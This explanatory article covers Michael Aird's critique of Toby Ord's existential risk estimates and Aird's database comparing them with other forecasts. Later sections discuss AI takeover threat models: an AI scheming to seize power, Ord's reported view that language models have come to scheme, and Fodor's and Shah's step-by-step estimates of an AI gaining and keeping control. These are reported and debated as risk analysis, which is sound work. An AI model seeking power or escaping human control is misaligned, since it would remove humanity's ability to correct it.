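# Michael Aird on reading and comparing Toby Ord's existential risk estimates

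## What did Toby Ord estimate, and what did Michael Aird do with the figures?

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In March 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book about dangers that could permanently end humanity's prospects. Most of the book describes those dangers and the science behind them, but Table 6.1 gives Ord's estimates of the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put the total risk at 1 in 6 and the largest single risk, from artificial intelligence, at 1 in 10.

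Michael Aird, an early reader, was then a new researcher at Convergence Analysis, a group that studies how to reduce existential risks. In April 2020 he posted a critical commentary on Ord's table to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he wrote as MichaelA. Soon afterwards he posted a public database that set Ord's figures beside all the other estimates he could find.

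### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode that shares his book's title. Existential risk is the chance that such a catastrophe will happen. By potential he means the value of the best futures humanity could still realistically reach. He pictures the futures now open to us as a very large set, which an existential catastrophe would permanently shrink to a few bad ones.

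Three kinds of event would do this. Extinction leaves only a future without people. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation leaves survivors with limited options. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues but is permanently stuck in a very bad economic or political order.

On Ord's definition, a catastrophe is existential only if its damage is permanent. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and perhaps one person in ten worldwide, but it was nowhere near an existential catastrophe because European civilisation did not collapse. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one. Existential risk therefore covers more than extinction risk, so Ord's numbers are not directly comparable with estimates of extinction alone.

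The definition also affects the date of a catastrophe. Ord discussed this with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He dates the catastrophe to when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that is the last moment when a deflection programme or a food stockpile could still have worked. Warming that passes the point of no return this century therefore counts towards his estimate for the next hundred years, even if the collapse comes later.

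### The table

The figures in Table 6.1 are credences, which are probabilities that express how strongly someone believes something rather than measured frequencies. Wiblin read most of the table aloud in the 80,000 Hours interview, and Ord repeated several entries to the Future of Life Institute. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) gives the rest of the table.

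| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
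| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

"Anthropogenic" risks come from human activity. "Unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose aims conflict with human values, though Aird queried Ord's exact meaning. The row for other anthropogenic risks combines dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and "our most radical scientific experiments". The unforeseen row covers dangers nobody has identified yet.

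The evidence behind the rows is very uneven. It is best for the natural risks, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries of them. Ord asked Wiblin and colleagues to suppose that the natural risk were 1% per century. The chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would then be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly far lower. Ord's figure for all natural risks together is 1 in 10,000 per century, which makes the chance of surviving that long about 82%. Supervolcanoes make up nearly all of the 1 in 10,000. Asteroids contribute little because astronomers believe they have found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across and about 95% of those between 1 and 10 kilometres, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

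This argument works only if the risk has not been rising, so it offers little reassurance about new technology. Ord acknowledged that it applies imperfectly even to "natural" pandemics, since air travel now spreads disease faster, while medicine fights it better. He still put their risk at 1 in 10,000, in the same range as the natural risks.

Ord had no such track record for nuclear war or climate change, and no clear mechanism of destruction. He told the Future of Life Institute that the scientists who model nuclear winter do not think extinction is likely, and he found it hard to see how extreme warming would lead directly to a collapse without recovery. He gave each a 1 in 1,000 chance mostly because he could not rule the worst out. After changes so large and so fast, he thought it hard to be more than 99% confident that humanity would come through.

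Ord's estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. His reason is that evolution does not select pathogens for killing their hosts, whereas a weapons programme or an omnicidal cult might design one to kill as many people as possible. This is a sensible reason for a large gap, but it does not establish a factor of 300, and Ord never claimed that it did. He called the numbers his "own subjective estimates" and told Wiblin and colleagues that a reader of the chapters need not feel compelled to accept them. He included them because he thought it "almost irresponsible" to write a book on these risks and describe them only as "serious" or "severe", words that could mean one in a million or something much higher.

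Ord gives the same warning in the book, writing that readers should not take the numbers to be "completely objective" and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". He meant them to show the right order of magnitude (power of ten). Taken literally, his margin puts the AI figure anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and Aird thought even that range too narrow. The total is also unconditional, meaning that it already allows for the precautions Ord expected people to take. He put the risk nearer 1 in 3 if people carried on much as they were.

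### From the rows to 1 in 6

Do the rows produce the total? The arithmetic that follows is original to this account, and Ord may have reached his 1 in 6 another way. Suppose that the risks are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of escaping all of them is then the product of the chances of escaping each:

0.9 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² × 0.999999 × 0.999999999 ≈ 0.822

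The combined risk is what remains, about 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6. To the nearest whole number that is Ord's 1 in 6.

AI accounts for about half of the combined risk. Without the AI row, the total falls to 8.7%, or roughly 1 in 11, so Ord considered AI more dangerous than everything else in the table put together. The two catch-all rows, for "other" and "unforeseen" dangers, are next at a combined 5.3%. That is more than engineered pandemics, though these two rows have the least evidence behind them of any in the table. Removing the seven smallest rows (nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all the rows beneath them) only lowers the total from 17.8% to 17.6%.

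A reader deciding whether to believe Ord's total risk estimate of 1 in 6 should first examine his 1 in 10 estimate for AI. Tripling his climate change estimate would add less than a fifth of a percentage point to the total. Tripling the AI estimate would raise the total to about 36%, and dividing it by three would lower the total to about 12%. Ord said that changing the AI estimate by a factor of three could easily be warranted.

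The assumption of independence matters less. People careless enough to lose control of AI may also be careless with pathogens, and if the risks are correlated in this way, the combined risk is somewhat below 17.8%. If each row instead gives the chance that its catastrophe happens first, the rows don't overlap and can be added, which gives 19%. Both corrections are much smaller than the uncertainty Ord stated for each row.

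### Aird's posts

On 20 January 2020, about six weeks before Ord's book was published in Britain, Aird posted *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (2020), which collects seven objections to putting figures on uncertain matters. The first two are that a numerical model takes time and that it may leave out things an experienced person senses but cannot state. The next two are that numbers make people overconfident and make further research look less valuable than it is. The fifth is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top item in a ranking of uncertain estimates to be an overestimate, because errors in its favor raise its rank. The sixth is anchoring, where people stay too close to the first number they see, and the last is that publishing odd-looking figures can damage a reputation. Aird took all seven seriously, but he doubted that several of them applied more to explicit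 numbers than to intuition, and he rejected the view that some questions are so uncertain that one should act as if they had no probabilities at all.

Aird's commentary on Ord followed in early April. He called the book excellent and was glad the table existed, but he thought Ord seemed too sure of his orders of magnitude. He found it unclear which kinds of AI disaster the 1 in 10 estimate covered. He also found the estimates for other environmental damage and the two catch-all categories surprisingly high. Finally, he asked whether people who accepted the figures ought to change their careers or donations, since the priorities 80,000 Hours then recommended did not obviously match Ord's ranking.

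Aird presented these doubts as his "independent impression", meaning what he would believe before adjusting to anyone else's opinion. Learning Ord's views had in itself moved his own a good way towards them, he wrote, because Ord had thought about the subject for much longer. If everyone reports only their adjusted view, a later reader who finds ten people in agreement cannot tell whether all ten looked at the evidence or one did and nine deferred. Aird thought the danger of this problem was especially great here because he knew of no other single source of estimates nearly as comprehensive as Ord's.

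In the comments, a reader called MichaelStJules, who had not read the book, wondered whether anyone else had worked as hard on these probabilities and how close their answers were to Ord's. Aird replied that the nearest thing he knew of was an informal survey from 2008, and that it would be good if somebody collected such estimates. He then did so himself, publishing *Database of existential risk estimates* on 15 April 2020 and thanking MichaelStJules for the prompt.

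In that post Aird explained that people had repeatedly cited the 2008 survey because they had nothing better, and that he believed it had influenced his own choice of career. He expected Ord's table to take over that role, perhaps for another dozen years. A wide range of estimates might reduce the influence of any single one. For the same reason, the first link in the post led to a blank template where visitors could write down their own numbers before seeing other people's. The database was an open spreadsheet, and readers could suggest additions and corrections. When one reader asked whether its entries were frequencies or credences, Aird replied that many of the original sources were unclear about this and that he had generally assumed credences.

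In June 2020 Aird made the case again in a five-minute talk at EAGxVirtual, an online effective altruism conference. He began by supposing that a listener had a billion dollars to spend on the future and had to choose which risk to spend it on. He came to prefer the talk to his post. In a review of the post dated 13 December 2021, he called the text "a bit too meandering and self-doubting" and referred readers to the talk.

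Aird had few regrets about the database itself. He ranked it among his most useful posts and said that he often saw others cite it. Risto Uuk, who was preparing a study of existential risks for a think-tank at the Estonian parliament, reported in February 2021 that it had led him to sources he had not seen. Aird found it "kind of crazy" that nothing much like it had existed earlier, given how simple it was to make. He had built it quickly, within four months of his first post on the forum and within two years of first hearing of effective altruism, and he concluded that other people could have done the same. He took this as a sign that the field still lacked many summaries and collections that would be easy to make and useful.

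By then he also knew how he would improve it, because he had started a more careful database of nuclear risk estimates. He said that if someone else built a better version, he would review it, point all his links to it, and probably pay for good work. The offer is still on the cover sheet of the spreadsheet, which Aird last updated on 1 May 2023.

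## What does the 1 in 10 for AI mean, and do Ord's figures fit together?

Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is the product of two guesses. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years, and about a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

The 50% had some outside support, since in 2020 it was close to the typical answer of both AI experts and the general public. For the 20%, Ord pointed out that the researchers trying to align AI with human values were finding the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. That is a good reason to doubt that everything will go well, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 20% in particular. Ord said that the chance of humanity no longer being in control could be between 5% and 95%. Multiplied by his 50%, that gives a risk of 2.5%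 to 47.5%.

### Which AI catastrophes the figure covers

Ord's 1 in 10 is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which includes outcomes other than extinction. He thought that an AI that went badly wrong might keep people alive, because humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. They would then live under its control, which he would still count as an existential catastrophe. His estimate for extinction alone must therefore be below 1 in 10. A reply in the thread *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*, on the discussion site LessWrong, also makes the distinction between extinction and existential catastrophe.

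Aird's question was about causes. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* he listed five kinds of AI catastrophe:

1. AI systems do not even try to do what their operators want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes the best-known version, in which an AI schemes to seize power.
2. AI systems try to do what their operators want but make catastrophic mistakes.
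3. AI systems faithfully obey a malicious or power-hungry operator.
4. AI systems serve the values people think they have, but not the values they would hold after reflection or ought to hold.
5. AI systems with no aims of their own do damage as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord's chapter is mostly about AI that seizes power. But he also wrote that the builders of an AI might care more about winning wars or making profits than about aligning it, and he mentioned "other threats", including deliberate misuse and a slow slide in which people hand over more and more power to machines. Aird could not tell whether these were in the estimate, and he saw three possibilities:

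- **Reading A:** the 1 in 10 covers all five kinds.
- **Reading B:** it covers some of them, and Ord thought the others negligible.
- **Reading C:** it covers some of them, and the others are real dangers that Ord did not estimate.

Aird wondered how small a "negligible" risk would have to be, given that Ord's table includes stellar explosions at one in a billion. He tentatively thought that each of the first four kinds could matter a good deal, and that none outweighed the other three together. Aird thought he might have reason to worry more than the 1 in 10 suggests if Ord had left some of them out.

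Suppose, for illustration, that the kinds of AI risk Ord left out add up to 5%, independent of the rest. The total risk from AI is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 14.5% instead of 10%, and the combined risk from the whole table rises from 17.8% to about 22%. The combined risk would rise less if Ord had already counted some of these dangers in other rows. For instance, the row for other anthropogenic risks includes dystopias, which might cover a tyranny that used AI to stay in power.

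Ord's later statements do not settle the matter. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that in the book he had focused on the scenario described by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also treated the danger that chatbots could help terrorists create a pathogen as part of pandemic risk. But *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a summary of an interview with Ord by the podcast platform Metacast, lists the development of bioweapons among the AI risks he discussed.

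The 2020 interview is a better guide to what Ord meant at the time. He described the 20% as the chance of humanity losing control to something smarter than itself. He also said he would be a lot less worried if advanced AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of goals. A system that only answers questions could still help a tyrant or a terrorist. The 1 in 10 is therefore probably an estimate of AI taking control, and anyone worried about misuse would need to add something to it.

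On this reading, the figure depends heavily on whether AI systems become agents. Ord said in 2024 that language models are not inherently agents, so the scenario in his book "doesn't directly apply" to them, although he expected people to build powerful agents out of them. By November 2025, according to Metacast's summary, he thought reinforcement learning (training by reward) had led language models to seek goals and even to scheme. In 2024 he gave no new number for AI, but he called the changes in AI risk mixed and said none of his main estimates had moved very far.

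### What the figures assume about humanity's response

Ord's unconditional total of 1 in 6 allows for the precautions people are likely to take. His figure of 1 in 3 is conditional on "business as usual", in which people mostly keep ignoring the risks while their technology grows more powerful. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-chamber gun. He expected people to take out one bullet before pulling the trigger, and thought they could take out both if they really tried. He was optimistic partly because he expected AI and biotechnology, as they matured, to produce near misses and displays of their power that nobody could ignore.

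Ord made 1 in 6 his headline figure because he thought the higher, business-as-usual figure would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. He also found business as usual hard to define, since it could mean that efforts stay at today's level or that they keep growing at today's rate. But the unconditional figure required him to guess how far people would follow the advice in books like his.

Suppose, as a simplification, that humanity either carries on as usual, with a risk of 1 in 3, or makes a full effort that removes the risk entirely. A total risk of 1 in 6 then means the two courses are equally likely. If governments unexpectedly began to take the dangers seriously, the total should fall even if nobody had learned anything new about AI or viruses.

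A reader commenting on the database post, which Aird published as MichaelA, argued that unconditional figures are "not directly decision-relevant". Aird agreed that pairs of conditional estimates would be more useful, such as the total risk if effective altruists did nothing and the total risk if many of them made working on it their career. But he said he would still act differently if he learned that AI was 100 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, or the reverse.

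The reader answered that this knowledge would matter only because it changed Aird's view of what would happen without further effort. In the reader's example, Alice tells Bob that there is a 5% chance that everyone will die from some cause X. Bob may decide that she is a crackpot. If he believes her, he may conclude that nothing anyone does will change the 5%, because it already includes everything people will do. He is more likely to think seriously about X if Alice says instead that the chance is 10% unless humanity takes X seriously.

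Aird replied that Alice could explain that 5% is the risk she expects, and that it would be 1% if people took X somewhat more seriously than she expects and below 0.1% if they took it as seriously as they should. He was also right that the conditional version is incomplete, because a 10% risk without serious effort might still be 10% with it. To decide whether to work on X, Bob needs to know how much difference the work would make, and he can't learn that from either the 5% or the 10%. The reader suspected that the real disagreement was over how many people in Bob's position would talk themselves into dismissing an unconditional figure.

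### How precise the figures are

Aird reacted to Ord's stated margin of error with "Only a factor of 3?!" and joked that the estimates might be off by a factor of 10 to 50. His serious point was that someone could study these risks for a decade, write a book about them, and still be unsure of the order of magnitude. He also noted that Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI could be at most ten times too low, because a risk can't exceed 100%, but it could be thousands of times too high.

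The commenter MichaelStJules thought the factor of 3 came from rounding. On a scale where each step multiplies by ten, the halfway point between two steps is √10 (about 3.16) times the lower one, so rounding to the nearest step changes a number by at most that factor. For example, an estimate of 1 in 400 becomes 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 300 becomes 1 in 100.

Ord partly confirmed this in his 2024 talk, where he said he had rounded his figures "usually to the nearest factor of 10". But three of the eleven rows are not powers of ten: engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks at 1 in 30, and other anthropogenic risks at 1 in 50. Rounding to the nearest power of ten would have turned 1 in 30 into 1 in 10, and 1 in 50 into 1 in 100. These three rows make up nearly half of Ord's total, and the √10 argument does not explain their margin of error.

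Rounding also explains only the difference between the estimate Ord had in mind and the one he published. The estimate he had in mind could itself be badly wrong. Aird made a similar point in reply to MichaelStJules, who had suggested that a precise answer is justified if there is only one reasonable model and its inputs are well known. Even then, Aird said, the model might be mistaken, and this doubt should widen the range. Ord had made the same argument in the book and in two earlier papers, so the narrow margin surprised Aird even more. MichaelStJules agreed that doubt about the model should count, and added that problems with only one reasonable model are rare outside coin flips and certain games.

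They also disagreed about what it would mean for Ord to be wrong. MichaelStJules thought it made no sense to call a credence about a single event accurate or inaccurate. On that view, a factor of 3 describes how far new information might move Ord's estimates. Aird pointed out that the book defines the probability of catastrophe as the credence humanity *should* have on the best available evidence, so others can judge Ord's figures to be more or less reasonable.

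A strict limit of a factor of 3 looks too narrow, even as a forecast of how far Ord might change his mind. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI estimate of 2% was "not all that different" from his 10%, and that it would not take much evidence to shift someone by a factor of five. These remarks fit a looser reading that Aird had also considered, in which Ord would not be surprised to be wrong by a factor of 3 and could be wrong by more.

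### Comparing the rows

Rounding affects comparisons between rows too. Any risk between about 1 in 3,160 and 1 in 316 rounds to 1 in 1,000, so two rows with that figure could differ almost tenfold before rounding. Ord gives 1 in 1,000 to nuclear war, to climate change and to other environmental damage, which covers overpopulation, loss of species and shortages of critical resources. Aird was surprised to see environmental damage level with the other two. He suspected that it was less dangerous, which is compatible with the rounded figures, but he admitted that he had no real argument for his suspicion.

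One fact that Wiblin took from Ord's book gives Aird some support. A study estimated that losing every pollinator on Earth would reduce global crop production by only 3 to 8 percent. This is only one kind of environmental damage, but people often describe it as a threat to civilisation.

Aird was also surprised that Ord rated environmental damage as ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics. He mostly distrusted his intuition because humanity has survived for so long. But that record is weaker evidence about modern pandemics, and about collapse or dystopia, so he remained slightly doubtful. In the 2020 interview, Ord gave a general reason for such gaps: the longer a danger's track record, the more evidence there is that it rarely strikes. Modern environmental damage has a much shorter record than disease.

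The two catch-all rows surprised Aird more. Ord puts the risk from "other" anthropogenic causes at 1 in 50, 20 times the risk from nuclear war, and the risk from "unforeseen" ones at 1 in 30, about 33 times. The "other" row has only five items, so at least one of them must carry a risk of about 0.4% or more, four times that of nuclear war. Aird guessed dystopias and nanotechnology were the main ones. He had no firm view on whether the two figures were too high, but he thought dystopias probably deserved more attention.

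Ord briefly explained his figure for unforeseen risks. He did not want to make it much lower because people discovered many of today's greatest risks only recently, and someone asked 50 or 100 years ago to name the main dangers of the coming century would have struggled. He said he was less able to explain why it shouldn't be higher, though he hoped that humanity would become better at managing risks of every kind. These reasons support a substantial figure, but they would support 1 in 100 about as well as 1 in 30.

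Aird asked what the ranking implied for careers. At the time, 80,000 Hours recommended work on seven problems, including nuclear security and extreme climate change but none of the five "other" risks. Aird suggested that if Ord was roughly right, the charity might publish profiles of some of those risks and put more emphasis on broad work that helps with many dangers at once, such as research into global priorities and better decision-making in institutions. He noted that Ord's own policy recommendations also included nothing specifically on the "other" risks. But he warned that the table shows only the size of each problem, not how easily people can reduce it or how many are already trying. He later added a remark by Michelle Hutchinson, then head of advising at 80,000 Hours, that its published list was never meant to cover every worthwhile career.

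Another reason not to read priorities straight from the table is that a danger can deserve much more attention than its own row suggests. Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war combines a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century with a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Yet he also estimated that war between great powers effectively adds more than a percentage point to the total risk, more than ten times the figure in the nuclear row. Johnny West, commenting on Aird's post, made a similar objection about climate change, arguing that warming could push nuclear powers into conflict and that Ord had judged its effects one at a time without considering them together.

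### Are the figures too high?

A commenter called Tobias, who had not read the book, thought Ord's estimates were generally too high. He found it hard to see how a pandemic could kill people in remote villages, in submarines and on the International Space Station. He also argued that if engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories each had about a 3% chance of causing extinction, smaller disasters of the same kinds, killing perhaps 10% of people, should happen much more often, but nobody had seen any.

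Aird answered the first point by noting that Ord's figures cover more than extinction. If only people in such refuges survived, civilisation might never recover, or a lesser disaster might kill them. Richard Ngo, another commenter, asked whether Tobias thought six people on a space station could repopulate the species. On the second point, he expected small engineered pandemics to come first, but only once genetic engineering was widespread, so their absence so far was weak evidence.

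A third commenter went further, arguing that killing 10% of people should be *less* likely than killing everyone. Only a narrow band of asteroid sizes would kill about 10%, for example, while anything larger would kill everyone. Tobias replied that several plagues may have killed more than 10% of the people they reached but none has killed everyone, and that small wars are far more common than large ones. Aird added that, according to Ord's book, the chance of an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hitting Earth in an average century is about 1 in 6,000, against 1 in 1.5 million for a larger one. The smaller asteroids are so much more common that the narrowness of the band matters little, and the third commenter withdrew the claim.

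The remaining, narrower claim was that some risks have no common "mini-versions". An AI with the means and motive to kill 10% of humanity would probably also have them to kill everyone, and a physics experiment that ignited the atmosphere would not stop halfway. The third commenter added that unknown risks should often be of this type, because people would have noticed the others by now. Aird partly agreed, but thought the lack of smaller disasters was also some evidence that unknown risks are unlikely. He also thought AI might well cause a partial catastrophe first, especially if it developed gradually. He called expecting small disasters before large ones a useful starting point that specific arguments about AI or nanotechnology could override. The third commenter eventually agreed with him that the main weakness in Tobias's argument was that most unforeseen risks will come from technologies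 that do not exist yet. Tobias said he was claiming only that a disaster killing 10% of a country was clearly much rarer than one killing 0.1%, not that it was 100 times rarer.

The argument came up again in 2024, in the forum comments on *The Precipice Revisited*, where a critic called Vasco wrote that he no longer deferred to Ord. He put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, more than 800,000 times lower than the estimate of yearly existential risk he attributed to Ord. To support this, he fitted a curve to conflict deaths in the deadliest years between 1400 and 2000, using 33 years or fewer. When he extended the curve to the death of everyone, he got a yearly risk below one in a billion.

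Commenters made the same point about model uncertainty that Aird had made in 2020. One said that giving almost any weight to a more pessimistic model would raise Vasco's figure enormously. For example, a one in a thousand chance that the true yearly risk is one in a million would by itself contribute one in a billion, well over a hundred times his estimate. Vasco answered that the record of past wars is a reason to give such models very little weight. He compared his confidence to being sure that no child born in 2024 will grow tall enough to reach the Sun. A critic replied that people are sure of this because of what they know about bones, food and air, and would be much less sure if they had only a list of past heights. That is a good answer, because a few dozen bad years are weak evidence about a kind of war that has never happened. But the critic admitted to having no satisfactory model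 of extinction through nuclear war to offer instead.

Even if Vasco is right about nuclear war and volcanoes, Ord's total hardly changes. The risks that make up most of it have no long record of smaller catastrophes to fit such a curve to.

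## How do Ord's figures compare with other people's?

Ord's total of 1 in 6 is close to the middle of the other totals Aird collected, which range from about 1% to about 50% for a century. His 1 in 10 for AI is in the upper half of a much wider range, from 0.05% to 50%. But few of the people who made these estimates were estimating exactly the same thing, and many had read one another's work.

### What is in the database

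Aird (2020) sorted the estimates into three sheets. The main sheet has unconditional estimates of extinction, existential catastrophe and similar outcomes. The second has conditional estimates, such as Ord's 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential. The third covers less extreme events, such as the nuclear war itself. Aird put little into it because such estimates are easier to find elsewhere.

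Each row gives the estimator, the year, exactly what they estimated, the estimate as a percentage, and the source. Other columns record whether Aird had properly read the source and whether the estimate also appears in an appendix by Beard and colleagues, from which he took many of his entries.

That appendix belongs to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods…*, a review of the ways researchers put numbers on existential risks, which came out shortly before Ord's book. Beard and colleagues found no best way to quantify existential risk. They wanted researchers to use structured methods more, such as the Delphi technique. In that technique, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They also found that people in the field often rely on poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist.

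Aird found the appendix after he had started his database, and wondered whether it made the database unnecessary. When he launched the database under the name MichaelA, he explained that he had continued because he had hardly ever seen anyone cite most of the appendix's figures. The appendix also lacked Ord's estimates and those from informal sources such as 80,000 Hours articles.

On the cover sheet, Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent of one another and that it is often hard to tell what people were estimating. Two figures under one heading may cover different periods, or one may be about extinction and the other about existential catastrophe. Aird also partly reconstructed some of the figures himself. For nuclear war, he multiplied two numbers from an 80,000 Hours article to get a loss of 0.6% to 6% of humanity's future potential, and noted that he might have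 misread the author.

### The survey everyone cited

The figures Aird had seen so often came from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in 2008. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 19%. According to Beard and colleagues, only 13 people took part. Aird quoted the biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who warned that the results were probably "highly subjective and unreliable", since nobody had corrected for who chose to respond or trained the respondents in judging probabilities.

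The 19% supports Ord's 17% less than it seems to, because the estimates for individual risks differ. The survey's median for AI was 5%, half of Ord's figure. Its median for nanotechnology weapons was also 5%, while Ord gave 2% to nanotechnology and four other dangers combined. Its medians were 1% for nuclear war, ten times Ord's estimate, and 0.05% for natural pandemics, five times his. The respondents were also estimating only extinction, so their figures for existential catastrophe would presumably have been higher.

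A 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong allows a closer comparison, because it covers both extinction and a collapse without recovery. Its estimate for asteroids over the next hundred years, 0.00013%, is almost the same as Ord's. But its figure is a tenth of Ord's for climate change, a twentieth for nuclear war, and about one three-hundredth for supervolcanoes. Its estimate for synthetic biology is 0.0001%, over 30,000 times lower than Ord's for engineered pandemics. The report's estimate is much higher than Ord's only for ecological catastrophe, at 0.5% compared with his 0.1% for environmental damage other than climate change. Aird had thought Ord's 0.1% surprisingly high.

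Even people using the same model can disagree widely. David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global disasters, calculated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's future potential by about 0.29% *each year*, nearly three times Ord's estimate for a whole century. One of his inputs was a survey he sent to 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including himself. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051% a year.

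### A thousandfold spread on AI

The estimates for AI matter most, since AI makes up more than half of Ord's total. Besides the 2008 survey, the database includes a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers and estimates by three AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris. The two lowest figures came from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and James Fodor, who wrote a critique of Ord's book.

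| Estimator | Year | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 2008 | 5% | Human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI |
| Survey of AI experts | 2017 | 5% | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction |
| Christiano | 2019 | about 10% | Expected loss of the future's value from failing to align AI |
| Shah | 2020 | about 5% | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans |
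| Ord | 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 |
| Shlegeris | 2020 | 50% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, with no date given |
| Garfinkel | 2020 | 0.1–1% | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century |
| Fodor | 2020 | 0.05% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, but part of that gap exists because the figures answer different questions. Christiano's 10% is the share of the future's value he expects to be lost, so it could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. He also called it "kind of a random number" and said he would give different ones if asked again. The 2017 survey set no deadline, and the 2008 survey did not cover catastrophes that leave people alive.

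Shah's estimates vary greatly with the conditions attached. Aird read Shah's comments as putting the risk at about 5% overall, about 10% without further work by people concerned with the long-term future, and about 70% if AI abilities made a sudden jump. The 5% and 70% figures are consistent only if Shah thought the chance of a sudden jump was 7% or less. Someone who accepted the 70% figure but thought a jump had a 50% chance would put the overall risk at 35% or more. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous each kind of AI development would be and still publish very different overall estimates.

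Some of the figures are also unstable. In a 2014 interview, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 report, put the chance of humanity not surviving AI at a third, then 40% or 50%, and said his number "fluctuates a lot". By 2020 his estimate was 5% to 30%.

None of this explains the gap between Ord and Fodor. Both estimated the chance that AI would take permanent control or wipe people out within a century, and Fodor's figure was 200 times lower.

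### Fodor's case against Ord

Fodor complained that Ord's book runs to over 400 pages without explaining how he reached his numbers, so that nobody can check them. He broke his own estimate into steps that critics could attack one at a time, and Shah did so in the comments, putting his own numbers on the same steps:

| Step | Fodor | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Within a century, people build AI that outperforms humans at almost everything | 50% | 80% |
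| The AI gains the power to take over | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to take over | 10% | 30% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 99% |
| **All four** | **0.05%** | **1.2%** |

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Fodor and Ord both put the first step at 50%, so they disagree only about what happens after someone builds such a system. Ord put the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20%, while Fodor's last three steps multiply to 0.1%.

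On the second step, Fodor argued that intelligence alone does not bring power. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained control of much of the world. Fodor replied that none of them was the greatest mind of his generation. They took over existing organisations by inspiring loyalty and fear, which he thought would be hard for an AI without a body. Shah saw no reason why an AI could not deal with people through a screen, as everyone else was doing during the Covid pandemic. He added that if power comes from some ability other than intelligence, future AI might be superhuman at that too.

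Shah's figure for this step is still lower than Fodor's, because he expected many AI systems to coexist and doubted that one could overpower all the rest. He thought it more likely that a large share of the world's AI systems would want power and cooperate to get it. Including that scenario, he gave 80% for the first step, 10% for a successful takeover and 99% for the takeover being permanent, or about 8% in all. That is close to Ord's 10%, although Shah reached it using different numbers.

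The third step is about motive. Fodor thought Ord had assumed an AI that tries to get as much reward as possible, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. He also expected scientists to simulate a human brain on a computer before they built general AI by other means, and thought people could bring up such a mind much as they bring up children. Shah agreed that Ord's argument was open to this criticism, but preferred a different argument. He said researchers have built nearly all AI systems to pursue a fixed objective, and a superintelligent system of this kind would find power useful whatever its objective was. Another commenter, who was also worried about AI, rejected Shah's argument because real systems are nowhere near perfect at pursuing objectives. He said one might as well oppose bigger bombs because a large enough bomb would collapse into a black hole.

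The fourth step accounts for most of the difference between Fodor's 0.05% and Shah's 1.2%. Fodor argued that an AI's values could change over time, as human values do, so its rule over people might not last. Shah thought there was less than a 1% chance that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later change its mind and let people go. Fodor's 10% for this step seems too low. For humanity to recover, the AI's values would have to change in people's favour while it still held all the power, and he gave no reason to expect that nine times out of ten.

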